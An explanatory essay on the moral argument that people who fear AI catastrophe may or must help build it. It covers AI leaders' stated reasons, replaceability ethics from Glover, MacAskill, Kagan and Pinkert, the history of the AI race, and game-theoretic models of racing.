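# The moral argument for building potentially dangerous AI because abstaining would be worse

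## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The participation argument is the moral argument that people who think AI could cause a catastrophe may, or even must, help to build it, because abstaining would have worse results. Heads of leading AI companies have used it to explain their choices, and researchers weigh it when one of those companies offers them a job.

The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these systems but cannot fully predict how they will behave. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If developers fail to align a system much more capable than people, or if someone uses such a system to cause destruction, the result might be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control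 over its future.

Some of the people building AI think this quite likely. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces much of that month's public alarm to Coxon's resignation. Two days after the resignation, Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people at the labs would build something they think could destroy the world.

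Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the cynical view that AI company leaders do not mean their warnings and talk of extinction to make their product sound impressive. Alexander replies that they gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. Elon Musk, for example, warned in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and in July 2023, as Pastis (2023) reported in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*, he announced his own AI company, xAI. Sincere people can still rationalise, but if the fear is real, the builders should explain why they continue, and several of them have done so.

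### What the builders say

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written the fullest account across several essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away. He also thought nobody could stop it, because if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going.

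By September, Amodei had shifted his emphasis to pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, by agreement or law, so that safety work can keep up. He still thought abstaining was the wrong response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In his view, those benefits include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

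In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) returned to a question that had troubled him early in his career: whether to work on AI at all. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on who builds AI and how, rather than being fixed. They depend on what safeguards developers put in place, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks a company that did these things well could leave the world at lower risk than if it had never existed, partly through what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful and successful developer pulls its rivals towards safer practice. He still rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it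 ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Amodei's promise to stop if he learns that nobody can build AI safely shows that his case depends on the claim that building it carefully makes a difference. If care made no difference, his reason for taking part would no longer hold. Someone who relied only on the thought that others would build AI anyway would have no particular reason to quit on learning that nobody can build it safely, since quitting would change nothing.

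Anthropic's official version of the argument is shorter and appears in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to people who care less about safety.

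Geoffrey Hinton's version is the best known, though it is hardly a defence. Hinton did much of the neural network research that underlies today's systems. When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he partly regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "I console myself with the normal excuse", which was that somebody else would have done it if he had not. By then he had given up an earlier answer to questions about the danger. According to McNicoll, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, on the appeal of a "technically sweet" problem.

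That leaves Hinton's remark as a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused. It might reduce his share of the blame, but it gives no reason to think the world went better because he, rather than someone else, did the work, and he did not claim that it did.

The other large developers have combined the arguments differently. OpenAI emphasized the benefits in its 2023 plan for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that is smarter than people across the board). It argued that they were so great that stopping development for ever was neither possible nor desirable. A permanent stop is easy to argue against, but few opponents of fast development ask for one. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, focused on who would keep developing AI if others stopped. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month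 pause, because only the signatories would have paused. He thought a long moratorium would be worse, because chips would keep improving and, when it ended, almost anyone could build what only a few companies, whose leaders know one another, can build now.

Musk gives a different kind of reason. In June 2025, in an interview reported in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*, he said he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to "make Terminator real", but concluded that it was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A few weeks later, presenting xAI's Grok 4 model, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. According to Fortune (2025), he then said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He explains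 why he wants to take part, but he doesn't claim in either remark that his taking part makes anyone else better off.

### The premises

Put together, and with the gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the person or company in question takes part.
2. A careful builder who takes part makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.
3. The benefits of powerful AI are large, and delay is costly.
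4. Taking part therefore has the higher expected value.
5. No moral constraint forbids taking part.

Together, these five claims imply that taking part is permissible. Few of the people above assert all of them. Hinton's remark covers only (1), OpenAI's relies on (3), and Amodei comes closest to asserting all five, though he says little about (5).

Step (4) follows from the three before it only if taking part has a higher expected value than abstaining. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The comparison is between the world in which a company takes part and the counterfactual world in which it acts otherwise, not the world before anyone built AI.

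Suppose, using invented figures, that careless developers working alone would create a 12% risk of human extinction, and that the risk would fall to 10% if a careful developer joined them. If the others are certain to go ahead, joining lowers the risk by two percentage points, which saves 160 million lives in expectation in a population of eight billion. By this measure, the careful developer is right to join, even though it would be helping to build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

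Now suppose there is only an even chance that anyone would build powerful AI without the newcomer, but it is certain to be built if the newcomer joins. Abstaining leaves a risk of 6%, and joining raises it to 10%. In general, let q be the probability that others build it without the newcomer, r₀ the risk of extinction if they do, and r₁ the risk if the newcomer joins. Joining lowers the risk only when r₁ < q × r₀. With the figures above, q has to be more than about 83%. The argument therefore depends heavily on confidence that "it is coming anyway", and a modest doubt about that can mean that joining raises the risk.

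The benefits of success can still favor joining. In the even-chance case, joining raises the probability of a good outcome from 44% to 90% but adds four percentage points of extinction risk. If a world without powerful AI is assigned a value of zero, joining has the higher expected value unless extinction is more than 11.5 times as bad as success is good. Whether it is that bad depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, often only those now alive. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, whoever lives them, and extinction would prevent all of them.

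There is some tension between (1) and (3). If rivals would build powerful AI nearly as fast, then the cures should arrive nearly as fast too, and one company's refusal costs patients only the difference. Amodei's September sentence joins the two costs of abstaining with an "or", and I think it has to be read that way — 

a company that abstains cannot be guilty of both in full.

Critics have objected most strongly to (2). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that good work by developers will reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and adds that nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. (2) is a weaker claim than Amodei's, because it requires the careful builder only to make the risk smaller than it would otherwise be, not to make it small. Mowshowitz disputes the weaker claim too. He argues that a leading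 company pushes its rivals to move faster as well as to take more care, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of care badly inadequate, so he thinks the added care does not make up for the added speed.

Premise (5) differs from the others because a person can accept every figure and still refuse to build the AI. A moral constraint might forbid risk imposition, which is exposing people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Another might forbid complicity, which is sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to what others do. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is a blunt rule of this kind, with no exception for products that a competitor would sell instead.

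### "May" and "must"

The weak form of the argument concludes that building potentially dangerous AI is morally permissible. Askell and Carlsmith give a clear example. They describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that participating is better than abstaining, and grant that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with it. This does not imply that those people act wrongly by staying out.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts a narrower version of the argument. He would work towards a dangerous technology only if there were truly no better way, and he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. He compares this to the Manhattan Project. If he had joined it to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to leave as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb. Anyone who relies on this version of the argument therefore has to keep checking whether their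 original reason still holds.

The strong form of the argument is that abstaining is wrong. A strict consequentialist, who holds that the right act is always the one with the best expected results, would accept this if building AI had a higher expected value than abstaining. Most people are not strict consequentialists. They think a surgeon who could save more lives by working every weekend may still go home. To conclude that someone must build AI, they would also have to accept a duty to prevent harm or provide benefits that is strong enough to require this particular work. Such a duty is hard to establish, since a person can also reduce the danger by testing models from outside the companies or campaigning for regulation, and can help the sick by going into medicine. The usual excuse for not helping, that it demands too much sacrifice, is weak here because AI companies pay very well, but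 a person could more plausibly object that the help might itself do harm.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who does not share the worry about catastrophe, comes closest to stating the strong form outright. In October 2023 he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. If he were right, a duty would certainly follow. But he equates failing to provide a cure with killing the patient, and a defender of the strong form has to show that the two are equivalent. His charge is also against people who hold AI back, and an engineer who turns down a job holds it back very little.

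### Who is deciding

"Taking part" covers several decisions. A researcher with a job offer has to ask what one more person would add in that role. She might do valuable safety work at a company that does harm overall, or speed up dangerous capabilities at one that does good overall. A company has to consider how it affects its rivals, the supply of talent and money, and the law. A government, or humanity as a whole, has to ask whether anyone should build powerful AI yet, and how fast.

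Whether premise (1) is true depends on who is abstaining. It is almost certainly true for the researcher, because the company will hire the next candidate and carry on. It is plausible for a single company, and Amodei asserts it. It is false for humanity as a whole, because if everyone abstained, no one would build powerful AI. People who say "it will happen anyway" about humanity as a whole are predicting that humanity will fail to act together. That prediction may be correct, but it is no reason for humanity to want powerful AI built.

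The same people can therefore defend a company's participation in the AI race and deplore the race itself, as Askell and Carlsmith do. They write that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The two positions are consistent as long as no one uses the company's excuse for taking part to answer whether humanity should be racing at all.

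A national government is somewhere in between. It can pass a law that makes premise (1) false for every company within its borders, and after that the premise holds only because of what other countries do. Those countries can reason the same way about that government, and a treaty could change whether the premise holds for all of them at once.

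## Does it matter that someone else would do it?

If premise (1) is true, someone equally able will replace any researcher or company that refuses to help build powerful AI. To conclude that helping is permissible, we also need a moral principle. The obvious one is that an act isn't wrong if things would have gone just as badly without it. Arms dealers and weapons scientists relied on this principle long before AI developers did, and philosophers have argued about it for half a century.

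### The weapons scientist

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish edition of a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover thinks most people don't take this excuse very seriously, because it would also excuse a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, whose jobs somebody will always take too. Yet he finds it hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

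Glover separates the claim that an act makes almost no difference from the claim that it makes none. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't tip the result makes no difference to it. In an electricity shortage, by contrast, someone who keeps a heater on after an appeal to save power might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second for the whole community. Nobody could notice that, so it falls below what Glover calls a discrimination threshold, but the effect is real, and the blackout gets longer as more people leave their heaters on. Where harm is a matter of degree, he applies what he calls the principle of divisibility, counting an unnoticeable contribution as a fraction of the harm rather than as zero. If a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes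 a hundredth of it.

He argues for it with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. By the next week, the bandits have developed scruples. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and no villager loses a noticeable amount to any one bandit. Glover writes, "They leave after eating all the beans, pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Anyone who counts the theft of one bean as no harm has to accept that ten thousand harmless thefts deprived a hundred people of their lunch.

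The story is convincing, but it answers only part of the excuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics class, records one student's doubt that it proves enough. Each resident's share of the smog in Los Angeles is tiny, and assigning people their share of the harm doesn't yet show that any of them acted wrongly. Also, each stolen bean adds to the village's loss, whereas the scientist's work replaces work that someone else would have done. The story is therefore relevant to an engineer who says that her contribution to a dangerous AI system is too small to matter, but it doesn't help if she says instead that the company would replace her within a month.

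Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects a familiar reply to her, "What if everyone did that?" Fully described, the scientist's act is accepting a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the result would be no worse than if they all refused and others took the jobs. Ignoring what other people would do makes the question easier to answer, but acting on the answer can be disastrous. A country that ignored its rivals' likely reactions might disarm alone and be destroyed.

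Glover thinks side effects offer a more promising reason to refuse. Even if someone else would make the weapons, the scientist's choice has other effects. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have done. If he accepts, he makes weapons work slightly more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgment. Refusing on principle might do a little to change the moral climate of science, and he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. The job would also affect him. If he took it intending to work as slowly as he could without losing it, he would have to keep up a deception for years, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine dishonesty to one part of their lives.

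Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. When a small party loses votes, its remaining supporters become discouraged, and it loses more votes. A refusal could also start a spiral, though he admits it is hard to know where one begins or how fast it will go.

The side effects could still favor taking the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has little chance of finding other work. Glover's answer therefore depends on the person. A refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell would have had far more influence than most people's. By the same reasoning, Hinton's "normal excuse" was weaker for him, at the height of his fame, than it would be for a new graduate.

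### Comparing yourself with your replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) uses replaceability to guide career choice. He asks which careers do the most good and says he is not asking what anyone has a duty to do.

His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Suppose she would save ten lives a week there. The job is competitive, so if she turned it down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. Her own contribution would then be one life a week. She could instead take a job that pays an average of $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. Someone else would take that job too if she refused it, but they probably wouldn't give much away, so nearly all the good her donations do is her own contribution.

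MacAskill then applies this to work that many people consider harmful. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to be an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she declines, someone else will do the job and will probably cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be released. Sophie might cause less, since she cares about climate change and the typical petroleum engineer, he assumes, does not. So her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. MacAskill says that the people whom climate change will hurt most would all ask her to take the job if they knew this.

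Each step depends on an assumption about the replacement. The company must find someone who would do about as much work as Sophie, cause at least as much harm and give away less. MacAskill notes that the facts about replacement can be considerably more complicated than in his example. He doesn't pursue the complications because they don't affect the basic philosophical point, but they matter to anyone who wants to apply it.

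He does consider cases where Sophie harms different people than her replacement would have. A financial trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades than her replacement would, so some people are worse off because she took the job. He still thinks the job can be the better choice if she does less damage overall than her replacement, since she doesn't intend the harm. He compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage as her replacement, the good her donations do must greatly outweigh the harm she causes. He thinks it would be wrong to bomb a munitions factory to save 101 people, knowing that the bombing would kill 100 civilians.

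His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and people admire him for it. Under an absolute rule against working for evil organizations, he would have acted wrongly.

MacAskill does not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards. He thinks that a morally sensitive person would find it very hard to do such work, that it would discredit the idea of earning to give, and that the moral reasons against it, apart from its results, are much stronger. That seems right, but hit men are as replaceable as engineers, so the difference must lie in how bad the work itself is. People who disagree about AI disagree about how bad the work of building it is.

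AI work also differs from Sophie's case in where the good comes from. She helps people with her salary, so she only has to do no more harm at work than her replacement would. A safety-minded AI company claims to do good mostly through the work itself, so it has to discount the good it does as well as the harm. If another company would have done nine-tenths of the same safety research, only the remaining tenth is its own contribution.

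### Harms that a replacement would not have caused

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks people who use it often miss some of the harm they do.

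Governments rarely know enough to use the argument that someone else would make the sale. Even if there are other sellers, a government would need to know how much they could supply and when, what they would charge, and whether their own governments might refuse them licenses. If Britain sells weapons to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, for example, the Bahraini government can spend what it saves on more weapons. Christensen adds that buyers usually have a reason for choosing a particular supplier, such as quality or price, so an official should start by presuming that a sale does make a difference. The same presumption makes it awkward for an AI company to tell critics that its models change nothing if it also tells investors that they are better than its rivals'.

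Christensen grants that, in some cases, the same weapons would have arrived from elsewhere and done the same damage. He argues that a sale can still hurt the regime's victims by insulting them. They see a foreign government arming the people who beat them, and reasonably conclude that it cares little about what happens to them. He calls this an expressed harm and argues that even a consequentialist should count it, because it makes people's lives worse.

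Perhaps another country's sale would have insulted them just as much. Christensen answers that offers insult people too, and that one country's offer doesn't replace another's as a sale does. A regime that buys its tear gas from one country doesn't buy the same gas from another, but both countries can offer it. Britain has invited representatives of Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, among others, to a large arms fair in London, and those invitations add an insult whatever other countries do.

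A seller might protest that it does care about the victims and sells only when it is sure the sale makes no difference. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a shorter piece on the same argument, replies that the victims can't see the seller's intentions. He compares the seller to an employer who rejects a job applicant because another was better qualified, but whose behavior gives the applicant reason to suspect racism. The applicant receives an insulting message whether or not the employer meant to send one.

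The insult is a small harm compared with what the weapons do, and Christensen accepts that a sale might bring benefits that outweigh it. Selling in secret would also avoid it. He replies that the arms trade needs to be open for other reasons, such as preventing corruption. That is sensible, but he is conceding that the insult depends on people finding out. I think his distinction between harms that replace one another and harms that add up is more useful than the insult itself. If an AI company releases a dangerous model that a rival would have released the same week, its harm replaces the rival's, but if its presence in the market makes all its rivals hurry, the harm from their haste is additional.

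### When nobody alone makes a difference

Sometimes a group makes things worse even though no single member does. Each of a hundred suppliers, for example, can truthfully give the excuse that the other ninety-nine would have made up for its absence.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in most cases like this people do make a difference in expectation. His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken, assuming the chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about that many. Most purchases then have no effect on the number of chickens raised, but a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy one has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting whether another 25 chickens suffer. In expectation, that is one chicken's suffering. The crate's size doesn't change this, because a larger crate lowers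 the chance and raises the harm in the same proportion.

Kagan's method also applies to the weapons scientist, though he doesn't discuss that case. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving the post empty would prevent 1,000 deaths, and there is a 95% chance that someone just as capable would fill it. Refusing then saves 50 lives in expectation. People often say that someone else would certainly do it when they only know that someone else probably would, which is a much weaker excuse.

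Kagan excuses people who really are certain that their purchase will make no difference. He imagines an organization called the Friends of Chicken Consumption, which phones him with proof that his butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day. His would be the 67th, and because 67 is not a multiple of 25, buying it changes nothing. Kagan says a consequentialist has no objection to the purchase, setting aside any influence on other shoppers.

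He also rejects dividing the results equally among everyone who took part. If five people save 25 lives when four could have done it, an equal share credits each of them with five lives. The fifth person could then justify joining in rather than saving someone else, who dies as a result. This objection counts against dividing the blame for an all-or-nothing catastrophe equally among everyone who helped to cause it. It does not undermine Glover's treatment of the bandits, because Glover applies divisibility only where harm is a matter of degree.

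Kagan thinks people can rarely be certain that their actions will make no difference, but Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, argues that they can be in ordinary markets. A rich warlord will buy the number of weapons his strategy requires at almost any price, so each dealer can know that another will supply whatever she doesn't. Pinkert finds it hard to believe that none of the dealers does anything wrong.

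To find out what is wrong, he imagines two factories on opposite sides of a river. Ann owns one and Ben owns the other, and each employs 100 people. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish that 100 people downstream depend on. If only one owner switches to clean production, that owner's factory can't compete and closes, and the fish die anyway. If both switch, both factories and the fish survive. This table gives the number of people who keep their livelihoods.

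| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

Ann can still use Kagan's method if she doesn't know what Ben will do. Let *p* be the chance that Ben produces cleanly. Polluting then preserves 200 − 100*p* livelihoods on average, and producing cleanly preserves 100 + 200*p*, so she should produce cleanly if *p* is more than one-third. But suppose she knows that Ben will pollute whatever she does, and he knows the same about her. Each then does best by polluting, and together they preserve 200 livelihoods when they could have preserved 300.

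Pinkert thinks neither Ann nor Ben should produce cleanly alone, since that would put 100 people out of work and save no fish. He faults each of them for what they would have done if the other had behaved better. Ann can say that stopping would do no good only because Ben would pollute even if she stopped. Pinkert therefore adds a requirement of character to the usual consequentialist one. People should do what has the best results given what others actually do, and they should also be the kind of people who would do what was best if others acted differently. He proves that if everyone in a group meets both requirements, the group achieves the best outcome open to it. So when a group falls short, at least one member is at fault.

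The proof assumes that people know what the others are doing, and would still know it if the others did something else. When Ann and Ben have to choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other, and both may pollute because of a reasonable but mistaken belief about the other's plans. AI companies are between these two cases, because they can see one another's products but usually not the models still in training.

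Pinkert cautiously concludes that the weapons dealer doesn't act wrongly by offering her weapons if others are offering far more than the warlord wants. But she must be willing to stop if enough of the others would, and he suggests that she should tell them so. She could do this by signing a contract that takes effect once a certain number of dealers have signed, or by withdrawing her weapons from sale. He admits that withdrawing them could do more harm than good if her employees lost their jobs as a result and the other dealers had no interest in cooperating.

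When Hassabis declined to sign the 2023 letter because only the signatories would have paused, he was in much the same position as Ann. Under Pinkert's requirement, he would have had to be ready to pause if his rivals did, and probably to tell them so, but he wouldn't have had to pause alone.

### A mugging

In 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that if Britain closed down its defense industry, someone else would supply the arms. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* responds with an example. Three young men come across an old man on his own. One of them is determined that they should rob him and can't be talked out of it, but one of the other two does the robbing instead. The essay calls it absurd to think the robber blameless because his friend would have done it anyway, and it is hard to disagree.

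The essay's explanation is less convincing. It says that consequentialists call an act wrong if it has bad consequences, whether or not someone else would have done the same. But consequentialists compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the old man would have lost his wallet either way. They could point to side effects, such as the chance that the friend would have lost his nerve or that the robber will find the next robbery easier. But the robbery still seems wrong even if there are no side effects. The essay explains this better when it claims that a person is responsible for what he does, even if somebody else was ready to do it.

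Two hypothetical killings help show how it can matter that someone else would do the act. In Bernard Williams's famous case, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if Jim, a traveler, shoots one. Many people who reject consequentialism think Jim may do it. Christensen points out that their reason can't just be the nineteen lives, because they wouldn't let Jim save the villagers by shooting someone in the next village whom the soldier had no plans to kill. It also matters to them that the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway. In Victor Tadros's variation, which Christensen also discusses, the soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it in his place. The villager is no worse off than if Jim had refused, but Tadros thinks Jim would surely be wrong to kill him.

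In both cases the villager can't complain that he would have lived if Jim had refused. That removes one objection to shooting him, but it doesn't give Jim a reason to shoot. Jim's reason in Williams's case is that he saves nineteen people, while in Tadros's case it is only the jellybeans.

The mugging changes in the same way if the friend would have used a knife, while the second man takes the wallet without hurting anyone and posts it back the next morning. Many people would forgive him, and the old man might even thank him, because the old man is better off than he would have been. The robber would still have to explain why he didn't stand in the way or call the police, and we would trust his explanation less if he had kept the money. As Butterflies and Wheels observes, people mostly use the excuse that someone else would do it when they would gain by acting or lose by refusing.

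Suppose that both of the old man's would-be robbers are equally willing, and each says that the other would have done it. Each man's excuse depends on the other's willingness to commit the crime. Pinkert makes this point about Ann and Ben, and it is why rival companies cannot clear themselves just by saying that another company would build the AI anyway.

Even so, the excuse seems to influence people. In three experiments reported in *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) found that participants held a contributor less responsible when that person would have been easier to replace. In one example, a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship in a village with plenty of other carpenters and blacksmiths but only one other tailor, and the tailor gets more of the credit. The experiments tested causal responsibility for successes, not blame, so they don't show that people judge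 muggers this way. Wu and Gerstenberg also cite Falk and Szech (2013), who found that more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Traders can tell themselves that someone else would make the deal. This helps explain why the excuse is tempting, but doesn't show whether it is a good one.

### From an excuse to a duty

For the strong form of the participation argument to succeed, taking the job must make things better, not just be excusable. Let *R* be the harm that the replacement would do in the job, *M* the harm that the person considering it would do, and *B* the good that this person could do elsewhere. If we ignore what the replacement would otherwise do, taking the job makes things better only if *R* − *M* is greater than *B*. With a perfect replacement, *R* − *M* is zero, so taking the job is no better than refusing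 it, and it is worse if the person could do any good elsewhere.

That someone else would do exactly the same thing can at most support the weak form of the argument, by removing the objection that taking part makes things worse. It can't show that anyone has to take part. That would require a replacement who would do enough extra harm to outweigh whatever else the person could have done, and a duty to prevent that harm. Williams's reluctant chemist has a reason of this kind to take part, because his replacement would develop weapons with more enthusiasm, but Williams thinks the chemist's integrity gives him a strong reason to refuse. Glover is less sympathetic to such refusals, but says we can admire people's character while thinking they made the wrong choice.

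The more closely the replacement resembles the person who might refuse, therefore, the stronger the excuse for building and the weaker the case for a duty to build. A company can use both arguments without contradiction, for instance by saying that its rivals would build equally capable systems but take less care. It then has to show that they would take less care, which doesn't follow from the fact that they exist.

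Being better than a replacement is also harder for an AI company than for Schindler or Glover's scientist. Schindler ran his factories badly and so did less harm than his replacement would have, and the scientist hoped to do the same by working slowly. An AI company that deliberately fell behind would lose the influence over its rivals that Amodei's race to the top depends on. It has to do the dangerous part of the work about as well as its replacement would, and make up for the harm with everything else it does.

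## Would powerful AI be built anyway?

People who say that powerful AI "is coming anyway" may mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody will build it just as soon whether or not a particular company takes part. A company that relies on premise (1) usually needs the second claim, which is much harder to defend. If a new company causes powerful AI to arrive two years earlier, it is responsible for that change even if somebody else would have built it eventually.

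The weaker claim is probably true. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose any race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but even they doubt that countries could stop AI progress for good by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Such threats might prevent the use of giant data centers for a while, but algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers could eventually build more advanced AI without giant data centers.

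The stronger claim matters because people could use the time to reduce the risk. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could reduce it greatly, if developers spent that time on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, rushing does more harm now than it did in 2023.

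### How the race began

In 2015 Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, seemed to be leading in AI. That May Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers as a startup would.

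Altman was deciding whether to start another AI laboratory, but he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from building powerful AI. His answer does not show how long Google would have taken to build it without competition from the new laboratory.

He, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. Musk kept worrying about DeepMind, and Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he said it was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI (2024) recalls that the founders realized AGI would take far more resources than they had first imagined. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, but Musk, according to Fortune (2024), insisted that it needed billions to be relevant beside Google. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft.

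Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and in April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Musk announced xAI in July, and Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence while agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity.

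OpenAI very likely sped up the race it feared, at least in products. Google already had chatbots it had not released, and it hurried one out when ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI's effect on the underlying research is harder to estimate, because DeepMind had aimed at general intelligence since 2010 and Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind all these chatbots, in 2017. Anthropic and xAI also feared the race, but their effect on it is even harder to isolate because they joined companies that were already competing hard. Both bid for the same chips and researchers, and gave the others one more competitor to watch.

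In 2015 Altman had one company in mind. Someone making the same argument now can point to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers. Premise (1) is more plausible than it used to be, partly because people who believed it acted on it. This history doesn't make the premise any less true for a company deciding today, but the founders of 2015 could not have relied on rivals they later helped bring about.

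### When racing pays

Game theorists often describe a race of this kind as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the table below to present the case for racing, which they then argue against. They have countries in mind, but the table applies to companies too. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

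| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

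The payoff of 4 for racing alone rests on the belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 3 because they think a winner might need a long lead to do that and would struggle to keep one. Rivals could sabotage the project or steal the finished model, and no leading company can reliably prevent theft by a determined state.

They also lower the payoff when both race, from 2 to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even if developers solved alignment, someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a losing country could start a war to stop the winner. A race would also make alignment harder. If it doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models.

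| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

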